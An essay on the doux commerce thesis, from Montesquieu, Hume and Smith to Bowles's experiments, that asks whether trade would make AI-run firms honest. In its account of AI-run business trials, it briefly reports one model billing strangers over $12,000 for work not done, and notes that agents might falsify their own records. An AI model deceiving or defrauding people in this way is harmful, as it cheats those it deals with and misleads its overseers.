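# The doux commerce thesis: does trade make people and firms more trustworthy, and would it work on firms run by AI?

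## What does the doux commerce thesis claim, and why ask it of firms run by AI?

According to the doux commerce thesis (*doux* is French for "gentle" or "sweet"), taking part in trade makes people behave more gently, honestly and fairly. People who live by buying and selling have to deal with strangers, keep promises to them and settle quarrels without force. Defenders of the thesis expect those habits to spread through a society as commerce does. The idea was at its height in the eighteenth century, when Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle".

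Nobody is sure who first used the phrase "doux commerce". Montesquieu never did, though historians have suggested the seventeenth-century French merchant Jacques Savary, and some trace similar wording back to Montaigne. The economist Albert Hirschman made the phrase the name of a doctrine in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982). His earlier book, *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), focused on rulers and the hope that growing markets would restrain their arbitrary use of power. In the 1982 article he turned to ordinary citizens. He gathered the old claims about them under the heading "The Doux-commerce Thesis" and contrasted these with the opposite view, which he named the self-destruction thesis, that markets wear away the morals they depend on.

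Hirschman also noticed that eighteenth-century writers were confident that commerce improved people but said little about how, perhaps because it seemed obvious to them. Most of the modern research tries to explain how, and the explanation matters a good deal when the trader is no longer a person.

### Four claims under one name

"Gentle" covers several claims. One is that people and nations that profit from each other fight less. Thomas Paine had this in mind in 1792 when he called commerce a "pacific system". Another is that commerce makes people more honest in their dealings, so that they use true weights, describe goods accurately and pay their debts promptly. David Hume and Adam Smith credited commerce with encouraging several virtues, including punctuality and frugality, and Hirschman thinks probity was perhaps the most important of these for the working of a market.

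A separate claim is that trade makes people fairer to strangers, so that they share a gain even with someone they will never meet again. Evidence about honesty doesn't settle this, because an honest trader can still drive the hardest bargain the other side will accept. The most ambitious claim is that trade leads people to moral universalism, which means applying the same moral standards to strangers as to their own family or village.

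One of these claims can be true where another is false, and this has happened in history. A merchant in the Atlantic slave trade needed a good name with his insurers and creditors and might keep scrupulous accounts with them, while his business consisted of violence against people who were party to none of his contracts. This is an extreme case of third-party harm, which is damage from a trade to someone who is neither buyer nor seller. A study that finds honest dealing between buyers and sellers is therefore weak evidence of how either will treat everyone else.

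### Conduct and character

Conduct is what someone does under given incentives, while character is what they would still do if cheating were safe. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only while the customer is counting it shows honest conduct when checked, but she doesn't have an honest character.

The most detailed eighteenth-century account that Hirschman could find shifts from character to conduct in the middle of a sentence. In a commercial handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704, the trader senses that he must be honest to succeed, and so "he flees vice, or at least his demeanor exhibits decency". Ricard's reason is that a scandal would damage the man's credit. Hirschman remarks drily that a bit of hypocrisy may have to be accepted. The words "or at least" are a large concession, because a man who avoids scandal to protect his credit has reformed his conduct, but we don't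 yet know whether his character has changed.

In much of everyday commerce, customers have no reason to care why a firm is honest, as long as they get the right change. The reason matters when checks on the firm fail, for instance when a buyer cannot judge the quality of what she bought, or when the firm is about to close and has no future business to protect. The problem is worse for third parties, who often have no business to withdraw from the firm.

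Two mechanisms correspond to the two halves of Ricard's sentence. A reputation mechanism keeps people honest because they fear losing future business. An internalised norm is a rule that people follow even when nobody is watching, because breaking it feels wrong. If commerce works only through reputation, the thesis is true of people's conduct but leaves open whether trade improves their character.

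Whether trade would make firms run by AI more trustworthy depends on how it affects people. If it works only through incentives, nothing in the argument requires the trader to be human. Any actor that plans ahead, wants future income and expects other traders to remember its behaviour has a reason to deal honestly, whether or not it feels anything. Trade might then discipline a firm run by software about as well as it disciplines a family business. But if trade works by shaping human feeling, through shame or through courtesy that becomes a habit, an AI system may have nothing comparable for trade to shape. Firms run by AI could then trade without acquiring the gentleness, or *douceur*, that the thesis predicts.

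Both possibilities need qualifying. Incentives depend on supporting institutions, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that some of these are missing for AI agents. People and companies have legal identities, which let others sue them and keep records on them. AI agents had no equivalent when Hadfield and Koh wrote, and without secure record-keeping an agent might erase or falsify its own history. An agent that can do this has little reputation to lose. As for feeling, the language models inside AI agents learned from human writing, including, as Hadfield and Koh note, economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave in markets. A model may therefore have some commercial norms before it ever trades. That might count as a sort of character, but it would come from training, and the doux commerce thesis is about how trading changes the trader.

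### What an AI-run firm is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as negotiating and buying, with little human input. An AI-run firm is a business in which such systems make the operating decisions, with few or no humans involved. The idea appears in the plans of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which has divided AI development into five stages. Stage three is agents that can work for several days, and stage five is systems that can function as entire organisations.

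Efficiency is one reason to expect movement in that direction. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which decisions pass along a chain, and each member may correct earlier errors or introduce new ones. The member with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last. In 2025 they thought this would usually be a human, but they saw "nothing inevitable" about it.

The best-known attempts to have AI run a real business began with a small automated snack shop in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month. A year later, Andon Labs had AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In an interview for Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Andon Labs co-founder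 Lukas Petersson says that these businesses have no human decision-makers. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and sub-agents handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. The café also passed a Swedish labour inspection.

"No human decision-makers" looks like an overstatement, at least in San Francisco. Andon Labs employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. In August 2026 Luna, the agent that manages the shop, recommended dismissing a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna had warned the worker repeatedly, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. A reporter for the news site SFGate visited the next month and found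 that Luna still needed people to approve its decisions and that its starting fund of $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI keeping the checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager. In Stockholm the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove, one of several mistakes described in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

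Purely digital businesses suit the software better because they need no physical work. In November 2026 the startup Skyfall AI launched Steve-001, a network of agents that runs three small online businesses Skyfall had bought. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another remains 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. During a routine website update, two of the agents kept handing the same task back to each other, because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to do it. The system then changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

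Other businesses still have a person in charge but are handing more of the work to AI. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes entrepreneurs who work alone and use AI agents for jobs they would once have hired staff to do, from answering sales emails to watching the finances. Attempts to remove people more completely have gone worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each had $300 and 72 hours to make money. None earned anything, and one billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

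None of these businesses has yet removed humans and prospered. Petersson expects that to change soon. He estimates that full replacement is zero years away for a vending machine business, about two for a company like Walmart and five for health care. He sells the technology and his own shop is losing money, so his estimates deserve some skepticism. But the question already applies to existing businesses, where people make the large decisions and AI handles much of the daily correspondence. A great deal of commercial honesty depends on small decisions, such as whether to mention a customer's overpayment or how to describe a late delivery, and an owner's conscience can't influence the ones made in emails the owner never reads.

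### Five games that researchers use

Much of the evidence on trade and morals comes from a few simple games that researchers run with real money, usually between anonymous players. Players typically meet only once, so a selfish player has no future business to protect by behaving well. The games are therefore better evidence of character than most observations of real shops, although players know that a researcher will look at the results, and some may behave better because of it.

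In the **dictator game**, one player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to another player, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing, so researchers read the gifts as a sign of generosity or fairness.

The **ultimatum game** adds a veto, so the second player can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. This makes a generous offer harder to interpret, because it may come from fairness or from fear of rejection. A rejection shows that the second player will give up money rather than accept a split they find insulting.

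In the **trust game**, the first player can send some of her money to the second, and the experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three. The second player then decides how much to send back. If she sends $10, he receives $30 and could keep it all, so the amount she sends measures trust and the share he returns measures trustworthiness.

In the **third-party punishment** game, a third player watches a dictator game. The dictator's choice costs this observer nothing, but the observer can spend some of his own money to take a larger sum from the dictator. The amount he spends shows how much people will give up to enforce a norm on a stranger's behalf.

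The **private die roll** measures cheating. Each player rolls a die where nobody else can see it, reports the number and is paid according to the report. Nobody can tell whether a particular player lied, but researchers can estimate how many did by comparing the group's reports with the numbers expected by chance. Suppose 600 people play and only a six wins the prize. About 100 should roll a six. If 200 report one, about 100 of the 500 who didn't roll a six lied, or one in five. In general, if a share *p* of players report a six, and nobody who rolls a six hides it, the estimated share of liars among players who didn't roll a six is (*p* − 1/6) ÷ (5/6).

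## What did Montesquieu and the Scottish writers argue?

Montesquieu, David Hume and Adam Smith popularised the idea that commerce civilises people, but each wrote only a few pages about it, and they disagreed about why trade would improve anyone. Montesquieu mostly credited contact between peoples. Hume emphasised the company people keep in prosperous towns, and Smith emphasised how much a cheat stands to lose. Montesquieu and Smith also believed that commerce did real damage, though later admirers have often skipped those passages.

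### Montesquieu on prejudice and mutual need

Montesquieu was a nobleman and former judge from the port city of Bordeaux. He made most of his case in *The Spirit of the Laws*, in the first two chapters of Book XX, which is about how laws relate to commerce. The two chapters fill about a page. He begins by apologising that the subject deserves more room, saying he would like to float along a tranquil river but a torrent is carrying him. Readers have had to fill in many of the steps he skipped.

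Montesquieu's famous sentence about gentle manners describes a correlation. He calls it "almost a general rule" that commerce and gentle manners are each a sign of the other. A few lines later he makes commerce the cause, writing that it "polishes and softens" barbarous ways. The French word translated as "manners" is *mœurs*, which the historian Anoush Terjanian, in *Commerce and Its Discontents*, explains as "shared public morality". She points out that Montesquieu called the *mœurs* gentle, not commerce. Trade could therefore be a rough business and still make the society around it milder.

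In the first chapter, Montesquieu gives knowledge as the cause. Commerce has spread knowledge of how other nations live, people have compared these ways of life, and "great goods" have resulted. He doesn't explain the steps in between. Presumably merchants bring home reports of foreigners who worship and marry differently but keep their promises, their neighbours begin to see local custom as one possibility among many, and prejudices that depended on ignorance become harder to hold. The philosopher Céline Spector connects the passage with Montesquieu's earlier remark that knowledge makes people gentle and only prejudice leads them to give up their humanity.

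Losing a prejudice would be a change of character, because someone who has really lost one needs no watching. But the change comes from contact with foreign customs, and trade is only one way to get that contact. A good travel book might do as much for a reader who has never bought anything from abroad. And a merchant may study those customs closely to strike a harder bargain.

The historian Francesca Trivellato (2016), in *Between Usury and the “Spirit of Commerce”*, complains that Montesquieu does not make clear whose prejudices he had in mind or how self-interest curbs them. Bordeaux, his own city, is an awkward case for his argument, because Jewish merchants there regularly did business on credit with Catholics and Protestants but could not join the chamber of commerce. Trivellato finds a similar gap in Voltaire, who in 1734 described the London Royal Exchange as a place where Jews, Muslims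 and Christians dealt with each other as if they shared a religion and kept the word "infidel" for bankrupts. Voltaire, who himself disliked Jews and Judaism, shows the traders behaving well at the Exchange but doesn't say what they think of each other elsewhere.

In the second chapter, Montesquieu argues that peace is the "natural effect" of trade. Two nations that trade depend on each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. In Spector's reading, trade leads to peace partly because nations fear losing business, but also because practice at bargaining teaches people to look for outcomes that suit both sides. A negotiator has to find out what the other side wants and leave it something, whereas a general has no reason to consider the enemy's advantage.

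The argument is weaker where one side needs the trade much more than the other, or where trading partners are also rivals. Montesquieu saw this in England, the commercial nation he praised most. He wrote that a trading nation has so many small interests that it can offend and take offence in countless ways, and that it would be more distressed by other nations' prosperity than pleased by its own. In a private note that Spector quotes, he called Europe the "tyrant" of the three continents with which it traded.

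In Book XXI, he added another mechanism, which applies to rulers. A bill of exchange is a written order to pay money in another place, so a merchant who uses one can move his wealth without carrying coin. A king could seize land or a cargo, but he could do little with a piece of paper payable in Amsterdam. Princes therefore had to govern with more restraint. Montesquieu credited the invention to Jews whom medieval French kings had expelled. Trivellato traces that story to a seventeenth-century legend, and no single person or group invented these bills, but his argument doesn't depend on who did. Montesquieu concluded that people are fortunate when their passions prompt them to be wicked but their interests make it better to be humane. He plainly expected the passions to remain, so the improvement is in conduct. Spector notes that he thought commerce could keep a moderate state from sliding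 into despotism but could not reform a country that was already despotic, such as Russia.

### What Montesquieu thought commerce spoils

Montesquieu writes that "commerce corrupts pure morals" in the same short chapter in which he praises it. He says that the laws of commerce ruin morals *for the same reason* that they perfect them, and explains this in a footnote citing Julius Caesar. According to Caesar, the Gauls had once regularly beaten the Germans in war, but became the weaker side after living near the merchants of Marseilles and trading with them. On this view, the same softening that improves a violent people spoils a people whose virtues depended on toughness. Terjanian criticises Hirschman for leaving the line about corruption out of *The Passions and the Interests*, since without it Montesquieu looks like a much simpler enthusiast for commerce.

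Montesquieu also writes in the second chapter that although commerce unites nations, "it does not similarly unite individuals". Where people live entirely by the commercial spirit, he says, they put a price on every human action and moral virtue, and do even the smallest kindness only for money. A note in Thomas Nugent's translation of *The Spirit of the Laws* shows that he meant Holland.

He then argues that commerce gives individuals a feeling for "exact justice", a strict idea of what each person owes and is owed. This feeling is opposed both to robbery and to the virtues that lead people to give up some of their own interest for somebody else's. A trader with this outlook won't rob a traveller or offer him a free bed. He will return your overpayment to the penny and expect the same from you.

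Montesquieu's example is hospitality, which he found rare in trading countries and admirable among peoples who lived by raiding. The Roman historian Tacitus had reported that the Germans thought it a sacrilege to shut the door on anyone, and that a host would lead his guest to the next house, where the welcome was just as warm. Montesquieu contrasts this with two later laws of the Burgundians, a Germanic people who settled in the Roman empire. One punished any barbarian who directed a stranger to a Roman's house. The other made the local inhabitants share the cost when one of them took a stranger in.

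The example doesn't quite support the claim. Montesquieu says hospitality had become a burden once the Germans founded kingdoms, but he doesn't say they had taken up trade, so settled government alone might explain the change. Still, the claim about exact justice is the most precise prediction in either chapter. If he was right, people in commercial societies should be unusually reliable about debts and unusually unwilling to give money away. They would do well in a test of honesty but give little in the dictator game.

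Later in Book XX, Montesquieu gives a clear example of trade harming third parties. In his account, Polish lords pressed their peasants for more grain so that they could export it and buy foreign luxuries. This trade benefited the lords and the foreign buyers but harmed the peasants. "If Poland had no foreign trade, its inhabitants would be happier," he concluded. He thought that without an export market, the lords would have had little use for so much grain and would have divided their large estates among the peasants.

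Montesquieu also wanted the law, and not just the market, to keep merchants honest. He objected to imprisoning people for ordinary debts but accepted it for commercial ones, because merchants lend each other large sums for short periods and need to be repaid on time. He admired a Genevan law that barred the children of insolvent men from public office unless they paid their fathers' debts, because he thought it created confidence in the merchants and in the city itself. He insisted that restricting merchants is not the same as restricting commerce, and observed that merchants face the most obstacles in the freest countries.

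The Scottish historian William Robertson repeated the praise in 1769, almost word for word according to Hirschman, but with little of this caution. Robertson wrote that commerce wears away the prejudices that divide nations, and that it "softens and polishes the manners of men". He added a political point of his own, that trade creates in every state a class of citizens with an interest in keeping the public peace.

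### Ricard's merchant

Samuel Ricard's manual for merchants is closer to everyday business. The passage that Hirschman quotes from it says that commerce affects people's feelings so strongly that a haughty man suddenly becomes "supple, bending and serviceable". He learns to think before acting and to be reserved in what he says, and he flees vice "or at least" looks decent. Customers can go elsewhere, so a seller who wants their money has to be agreeable to them. Over the years the manner might become a habit, but it needn't, since a shopkeeper can drop it as soon as a difficult customer leaves.

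The passage next mentions the merchant's fear for his credit, which is a more definite mechanism. Merchants of the time bought goods on credit, which they could do only while others believed they would pay. A merchant caught in a scandal might therefore lose the means of carrying on his business. The merchant in the passage worries about the opinion of future acquaintances as well as present ones, so his good behaviour extends to people he has not yet met, but only in matters they might hear about.

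Hirschman says that the manual first appeared in 1704, but an Amsterdam printer issued Ricard's *Traité général du commerce* in 1700, and the second edition followed in 1706. More importantly, Hirschman quotes from the 1781 edition, which, according to its title page, an editor called "M. de M**" had entirely redone on a new plan and considerably enlarged. Library cataloguers have identified the editor as Thomas Antoine de Marien.

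The lines about the reformed merchant may be Marien's, and unless they turn up in an early printing, they can be safely dated only to 1781. If Ricard wrote them in 1700, a practical handbook made the argument half a century before Montesquieu, which would suggest that merchants recognised it from experience. If an editor added them in 1781, he may simply have been repeating an idea that Montesquieu and Hume had already made fashionable. It is therefore risky to treat the passage as an early trader's testimony.

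### Hume on industry, knowledge and humanity

Hume's essay "Of Refinement in the Arts" (1752, originally titled "Of Luxury") defends comfortable living against moralists who had long argued that luxury softened and corrupted a people, with Rome as their standard example. Hume replied that "industry, knowledge, and humanity, are linked together by an indissoluble chain", and that all three belong to the more refined and luxurious ages.

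Hume's account starts with industry. When there are good things to buy, people have a reason to work, and he thought they come to enjoy the work itself as well as what it earns them. Activity in one field then encourages activity in others. An age that produces great philosophers and generals usually produces skilful weavers and shipbuilders too, and Hume doubted that a nation ignorant of astronomy would ever make a perfect piece of woollen cloth.

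Hume argued that people who know things want company. They move to cities and form clubs, where they show off their wit and their taste in clothes or furniture, and men and women meet easily. He thought the habit of talking together and entertaining each other must make them more humane, and wrote that "the tempers of men, as well as their behaviour, refine apace". This is a much stronger claim than the one about Ricard's merchant, because Hume says that the temper changes along with the behaviour. He explains the change by habit and pleasure, and doesn't mention scandal or lost credit.

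He thought the effect extended to politics, where governments that understand their business rule more mildly and even wars become less cruel. He blamed Rome's fall on a badly designed constitution and unlimited conquest, rather than on luxury, as earlier writers had. He admitted that some luxury is vicious, for instance when a man spends on himself what his family or friends need, but he thought banning it would not make anyone charitable. If the same man were too lazy or selfish to help others, the country would lose his spending and gain nothing.

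In Hume's argument, commerce supplies the wealth and the towns, but conversation, more than buying and selling, makes people humane. A clerk who spends fourteen hours a day alone with a ledger is engaged in commerce but gets almost none of this benefit. The historical evidence is also hard to use, because the ages Hume compared differed in wealth, government and education all at once. The connection he described may well be real even if trade is not the important part of it.

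### Smith on why dealers keep their word

Smith made the argument most clearly in his jurisprudence lectures at Glasgow in the early 1760s, which survive in a student's notes. They include the lectures in AdamSmithWorks' *Of Police*. ("Police" then meant the internal regulation of a country, including its security and the supply of cheap goods.) On the influence of commerce on manners, Smith began by saying that the Dutch, the most commercial nation in Europe, were the most faithful to their word. He considered the English much inferior to the Dutch but better than the Scots, and the commercial districts of Scotland better than the remote ones.

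Smith thought the Dutch were more punctual in keeping agreements than the English or the Scots because they made agreements more often, not because of national character. Self-interest, he argued, guides all of them. A dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts in a day cannot gain as much by cheating his neighbours as "the very appearance of a cheat" would make him lose. People who seldom deal with each other are more inclined to cheat, since they may gain more from one smart trick than they lose from the damage to their reputation.

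Smith contrasted merchants with ambassadors, who he said were proud of the advantages they gained by fraud. He reasoned that nations negotiate with each other only two or three times in a century, so a government can profit from a fraud and not face another negotiation for decades. France had had a bad name in Britain since the reign of Louis XIV, yet he wrote that this had "never in the least hurt either its interest or splendour". He thought states would become more careful if they had to negotiate once or twice a day, as merchants do.

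When Smith says that a dealer is afraid of "losing his character", he means the man's reputation, not his inner honesty. Smith's argument is about conduct. People deal more honestly when they have more future bargains at stake, and they should deal less honestly when those bargains run out. A Dutch merchant who moved to a place where he made one contract a year should therefore become less reliable, however long he had been honest in Amsterdam.

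Smith's prudent dealer will sometimes give up money he has a right to, because insisting on it might arouse suspicion. This looks like generosity to the customer, but for the dealer it is a cheap way to protect his other nineteen contracts that day. Someone who watched only his behaviour in the shop could not tell which motive he had.

At the end of the passage Smith comes closer to a claim about norms. He says that cheating becomes odious as it becomes rare, and that when most people in a country are merchants they "bring probity and punctuality into fashion". A fashion can affect people who have never worked out what they would lose by cheating. Children who grew up seeing promises kept would be shocked by a broken one, and might go on keeping their own promises even when it was no longer in their interest. Smith doesn't develop this argument, but it is the best account in any of these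 writers of how a merchant's calculation could become an internalised norm.

The argument depends on other people finding out about cheating, and Smith knew that they often can't. He told his students that nobody can inspect the whole of a large piece of cloth, so buyers have to depend on the stampmaster, an official who examined and marked it. He also counted weak contract law among the things that had held commerce back. Early courts enforced only agreements that both sides completed on the spot, and when they began to enforce others, a creditor could take the debtor's movable goods but not his land. Traders in Smith's Glasgow did not have to rely on reputation alone. The dealer in his example also risks his own name and money. Smith trusted the directors of joint-stock companies, who managed other people's money, far less.

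### Smith on dependence, and on what commerce costs

Earlier in the same course, Smith gave a different reason why commerce makes people honest. Paris had volumes of police regulations, yet somebody was killed there almost every night. London was larger and had two or three simple rules, but only three or four people were killed there each year. Glasgow likewise had fewer serious crimes than Edinburgh. Smith explained both contrasts by the number of servants. French nobles kept many servants and often dismissed them, and those dismissed had no other living and took to crime. In Glasgow almost nobody had more than one servant.

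Smith concluded that "nothing tends so much to corrupt mankind as dependency", and that commerce is "the best police for preventing crimes" because it gives ordinary people independent work at good wages. Hume had made a related point about politics in his essay, arguing that commerce made peasants independent and raised up a middle rank of tradesmen and merchants, who were the firmest basis of public liberty. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith wrote that Hume was the only earlier writer he knew of who had noticed how commerce freed country people from servile dependence on their lords.

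The word "corrupt" suggests that depending on a master damages character, but Smith's explanation is mostly about money. A dismissed footman with no wage might turn to highway robbery, a risk that a man with a decent wage won't take. The wage changes his incentives, and a slump could reverse that. This explanation also has little to do with honesty between buyers and sellers, and a steady job in a public workshop would presumably reduce robbery just as well. Smith's figures are weak evidence too, since Paris and London differed in many ways besides the number of footmen.

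Smith then discusses the "inconveniences" of a commercial spirit, at greater length than its benefits. The first is that it narrows the mind. A worker who spends his life on the seventeenth part of a pin or the eightieth part of a button has fewer things to think about than a country craftsman who is joiner, carpenter and cabinet-maker in one. Smith told his students that ordinary people in commercial nations were "exceedingly stupid", especially the Dutch, whom he had just praised for keeping their word.

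Smith thought commerce harmed education as well. Small children could do simple tasks, and in Birmingham a boy of six or seven could earn threepence or sixpence a day, so his parents sent him to work. In less commercial Scotland, where a child that age could not earn anything, even the poorest porter could read and write. The Birmingham boy grew up with no ideas to amuse himself with, and soon stopped obeying a father who lived partly on his wages. As a man he worked half the week and spent the rest on drink and riot, which led Smith to remark that the people who clothe the whole world "are in rags themselves".

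The last drawback of commerce is a loss of courage. When war becomes a specialised trade, most people forget how to fight. In 1745 four or five thousand poorly equipped Highlanders, in revolt against the British crown, marched through the richest parts of Scotland and into England without resistance from the inhabitants. Smith thought that only a standing army had saved the throne. Hume disagreed that commerce weakens courage. He argued that refinement might soften anger but strengthened the sense of honour, which is a steadier source of courage. He added that nobody doubted the bravery of the French and English, despite their devotion to the arts and trade.

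All three of the harms Smith describes come from the division of labour, the splitting of work into narrow tasks, and they fall on different people from the benefits. His honest dealer makes twenty contracts a day and has a reputation to protect, while the pin-maker makes perhaps one contract, with his employer, and sees no customers. Commerce might therefore teach a country's merchants to be honest while it dulls the much larger number of people who work for them, and both effects could continue for generations. Someone who met only the merchants would get too favourable an impression of commerce.

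### The mechanisms side by side

These texts give at least nine separate reasons why commerce might make people gentler or more honest. Several could be wrong without weakening the others. The last column shows whether each would change people's conduct or their character.

| Mechanism | Writer | How it is supposed to work | Conduct or character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of other peoples | Montesquieu, Robertson | Comparing customs weakens prejudice | Character |
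| Mutual need | Montesquieu | Each side would lose by breaking off the trade | Conduct |
| Movable wealth | Montesquieu | Merchants can put their money beyond a ruler's reach | Conduct, of rulers |
| Exact justice | Montesquieu | Commercial life sharpens the sense of what each person owes | Character, at some cost to generosity |
| Having to please | Ricard's manual | Serving customers bends pride into courtesy | Conduct, and character if the habit lasts |
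| Fear for one's credit | Ricard's manual, Smith | A known cheat loses more business than he gains | Conduct |
| Company and conversation | Hume | People who enjoy each other's society grow more humane | Character |
| Fashion | Smith | Where most people deal honestly, cheating becomes odious | Conduct that may turn into character |
| Independence | Hume, Smith | People with their own living need neither a master nor a crime | Mostly conduct |

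## Does commerce create the morals it needs, or use them up?

Adam Smith's dealer keeps his word because breaking it would put his nineteen other contracts at risk. This works only if his neighbours already think badly of people who break promises and believe each other's reports about who has broken one. Smith says little about where those attitudes came from. Perhaps people were honest before there were merchants, and their honesty made commerce possible. If so, commerce might depend on a supply of honesty that it can't replace.

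### Burke, Oman and which came first

Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament and the most famous opponent of the French Revolution, wrote in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that trade and manufactures "are themselves but effects, which, as first causes, we choose to worship". He thought they had grown up under the protection of older things, above all "the spirit of nobility and religion", and might decay along with them. He argued that a people with little trade could manage if it kept that spirit, because sentiment would take the place of trade, but that a people that threw away its old principles and then lost its trade as well would have nothing left.

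Burke supported free markets. Collins points out in *Commerce and Manners in Edmund Burke's Political Economy* that five years later he opposed government interference in the grain trade and called the laws of commerce "the laws of nature, and consequently the laws of God". He disagreed with the admirers of commerce about whether commerce produced good manners or depended on them.

The law professor Nathan Oman defends the opposite order in *The Dignity of Commerce* (2016). He argues that courts should enforce contracts because contracts support markets, and markets train people in habits that a liberal society needs. A seller has to work out what somebody else wants and make a persuasive offer, which is good practice for political debate. Dealing with strangers also weakens loyalty to tribe and family. Oman is especially interested in people who disagree deeply about religion or politics.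 They learn to set their differences aside to close a deal. After enough fair deals, some of them come to trust each other, and the rest have at least left each other in peace.

Movsesian (2018) sides with Burke in *Markets and Morals*, an essay on Oman's book. His earlier review of the book for Law & Liberty, *Is It Really Commercial Activity that Civilizes?*, argues that people bring probity, toleration and trust to the market from the wider culture, especially religion. His evidence is mostly recent. Western governments tried to spread liberal values by spreading markets after 1989, but national divisions in Europe hardened as the European Union grew, American voters turned against trade agreements, and oligarchs in Russia acquired public assets at very low prices through market reform.

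This evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. The Americans who disliked the North American trade agreement had lived all their lives in a highly commercial society with a strong religious tradition, so their views are hard for either side to explain. Russia is a better example, but its rushed sale of state property was very different from making twenty contracts a day, and Smith would have expected the buyers to cheat. Movsesian himself concedes that it is very hard to prove whether doux commerce works in practice.

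Burke could also be right about the past without settling much about the present. Hume's and Smith's arguments don't require that honesty was absent before commerce began. The more important question is whether commerce, once established, replenishes the honesty it uses.

### Hirsch's shrinking inheritance

The economist Fred Hirsch thought that it doesn't. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) he described the morality behind market economies as a legacy of the pre-capitalist past, which shrinks as people come to act more and more for their own advantage. Hirschman sets out his argument in three steps:

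1. Capitalism encourages self-interest, yet in its later stages it needs more collective goods and more cooperation, and self-interested people are bad at providing either.
2. Governments now have to manage the economy, and the officials who do so must care about the general interest. A system built on self-interest has no way of producing such people, so it relies on those whom older values formed.
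3. Contracts depend on "truth, trust, acceptance, restraint, obligation". These virtues rest largely on religious belief, which the individualism and rationalism of the market undermine.

The second step shows at most that markets fail to create public spirit, not that they destroy it. The third step describes real erosion, but it holds only if religion is the main source of honesty and the market is what weakens religion. Hirsch also blamed the anonymity and mobility of industrial society, but those are separate causes from commerce, since the Soviet Union had big anonymous cities and very little commerce.

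Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, had made a similar argument in 1942. He wrote that capitalism encourages a critical frame of mind, which people use first to discredit kings and popes and then to attack private property. Hirschman thinks the idea faded during the long post-war boom and returned in the 1970s partly because of game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither cheated. Yet real economies full of supposedly selfish people had not collapsed into mutual cheating, which is good evidence that people had been following cooperative norms all along. There is less support for two further conclusions this encouraged, that the norms must be older than the market and that they were now running out. The norms might just as well have grown up among traders.

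### Bowles's test

In *Is Liberal Society a Parasite on Tradition?*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) turned this worry into a model that he could test. He supposes that markets crowd out civic virtue as they expand. He also supposes that people rely more on markets when virtue is scarce, because selfish people can still trade tolerably well but would ruin a partnership or a commune. A society settles at the level of virtue and the extent of markets where both relationships hold. Over time, markets also wear down the traditional institutions that had supported virtue, so virtue falls, people rely more on markets, and virtue falls further.

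A simple linear model shows the size of this spiral. Let virtue be *v* = *t* − *am* and reliance on markets be *m* = *b* − *cv*, where *t* is tradition, *b* is a constant, *a* and *c* are positive, and *ac* is less than one. Substituting gives *v* = (*t* − *ab*) ÷ (1 − *ac*). If *a* and *c* are both one half, losing one unit of tradition lowers virtue by 1.33 units, because the extra reliance on markets adds a third to the loss.

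Bowles found some support for the crowding out, mainly in experiments where fines and payments weakened people's sense of obligation. But the model also implies that countries with long-established markets should be short of civic virtue by now, and he thinks this prediction is wrong. He used results from a public goods game that university students played in fifteen places. Each player receives some money and can put part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among everyone. With five players and a pot that doubles, a player who puts in a dollar gets back only 40 cents of it, but if everyone puts in a dollar, everyone gets two. In one version, players could also pay to reduce the earnings of anyone whose contribution they disliked.

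In that version, students in Boston, Copenhagen, St. Gallen, Zurich and Nottingham contributed the most, and those in Athens, Riyadh, Muscat, Dnipropetrovsk and Samara the least. Average contributions were higher where the rule of law was stronger (a correlation of 0.53) and where social equality was greater (0.65).

But Bowles also reports that when players could not punish each other, students in Samara, Dnipropetrovsk and Muscat contributed more than those in Boston, Nottingham and Zurich. The liberal cities did better only when punishment was possible. Free riders there usually responded to a fine by contributing more, while in the places that did badly, players often punished generous contributors too, perhaps in revenge. This looks more like good conduct under supervision than good character. Still, someone who accepts a stranger's fine and then contributes more has presumably absorbed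 some norm about what he owes to strangers.

Bowles acknowledges that none of this shows markets caused the difference, since liberal societies also have courts, elections and social mobility. He gives most of the credit to these other institutions and uses a small example to show how the law might help. Two strangers meet to exchange goods. If both deal honestly, each gains 4, and if both try to cheat, each gets 2. If only one cheats, he gets 3 and his victim gets nothing. If the other trader is honest with probability *p*, honesty earns 4*p* on average and cheating earns 2 + *p*, so honesty earns more only if *p* is above two thirds. Now suppose a court makes anyone who cheats an honest trader give the victim 1 of his 3. Honesty then earns 1 + 3*p* on average and cheating always earns 2, so honesty earns more once *p* is above one third.

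The payoffs are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. A trader who thinks a stranger has an even chance of being honest would cheat if there were no court, but deal fairly if there were one. The court makes honest dealing less risky, even if it doesn't improve anyone's character. This partly supports Burke, because fair dealing here depends on something outside the market. But it also suggests that a functioning state can supply some of what Burke expected from nobility and religion.

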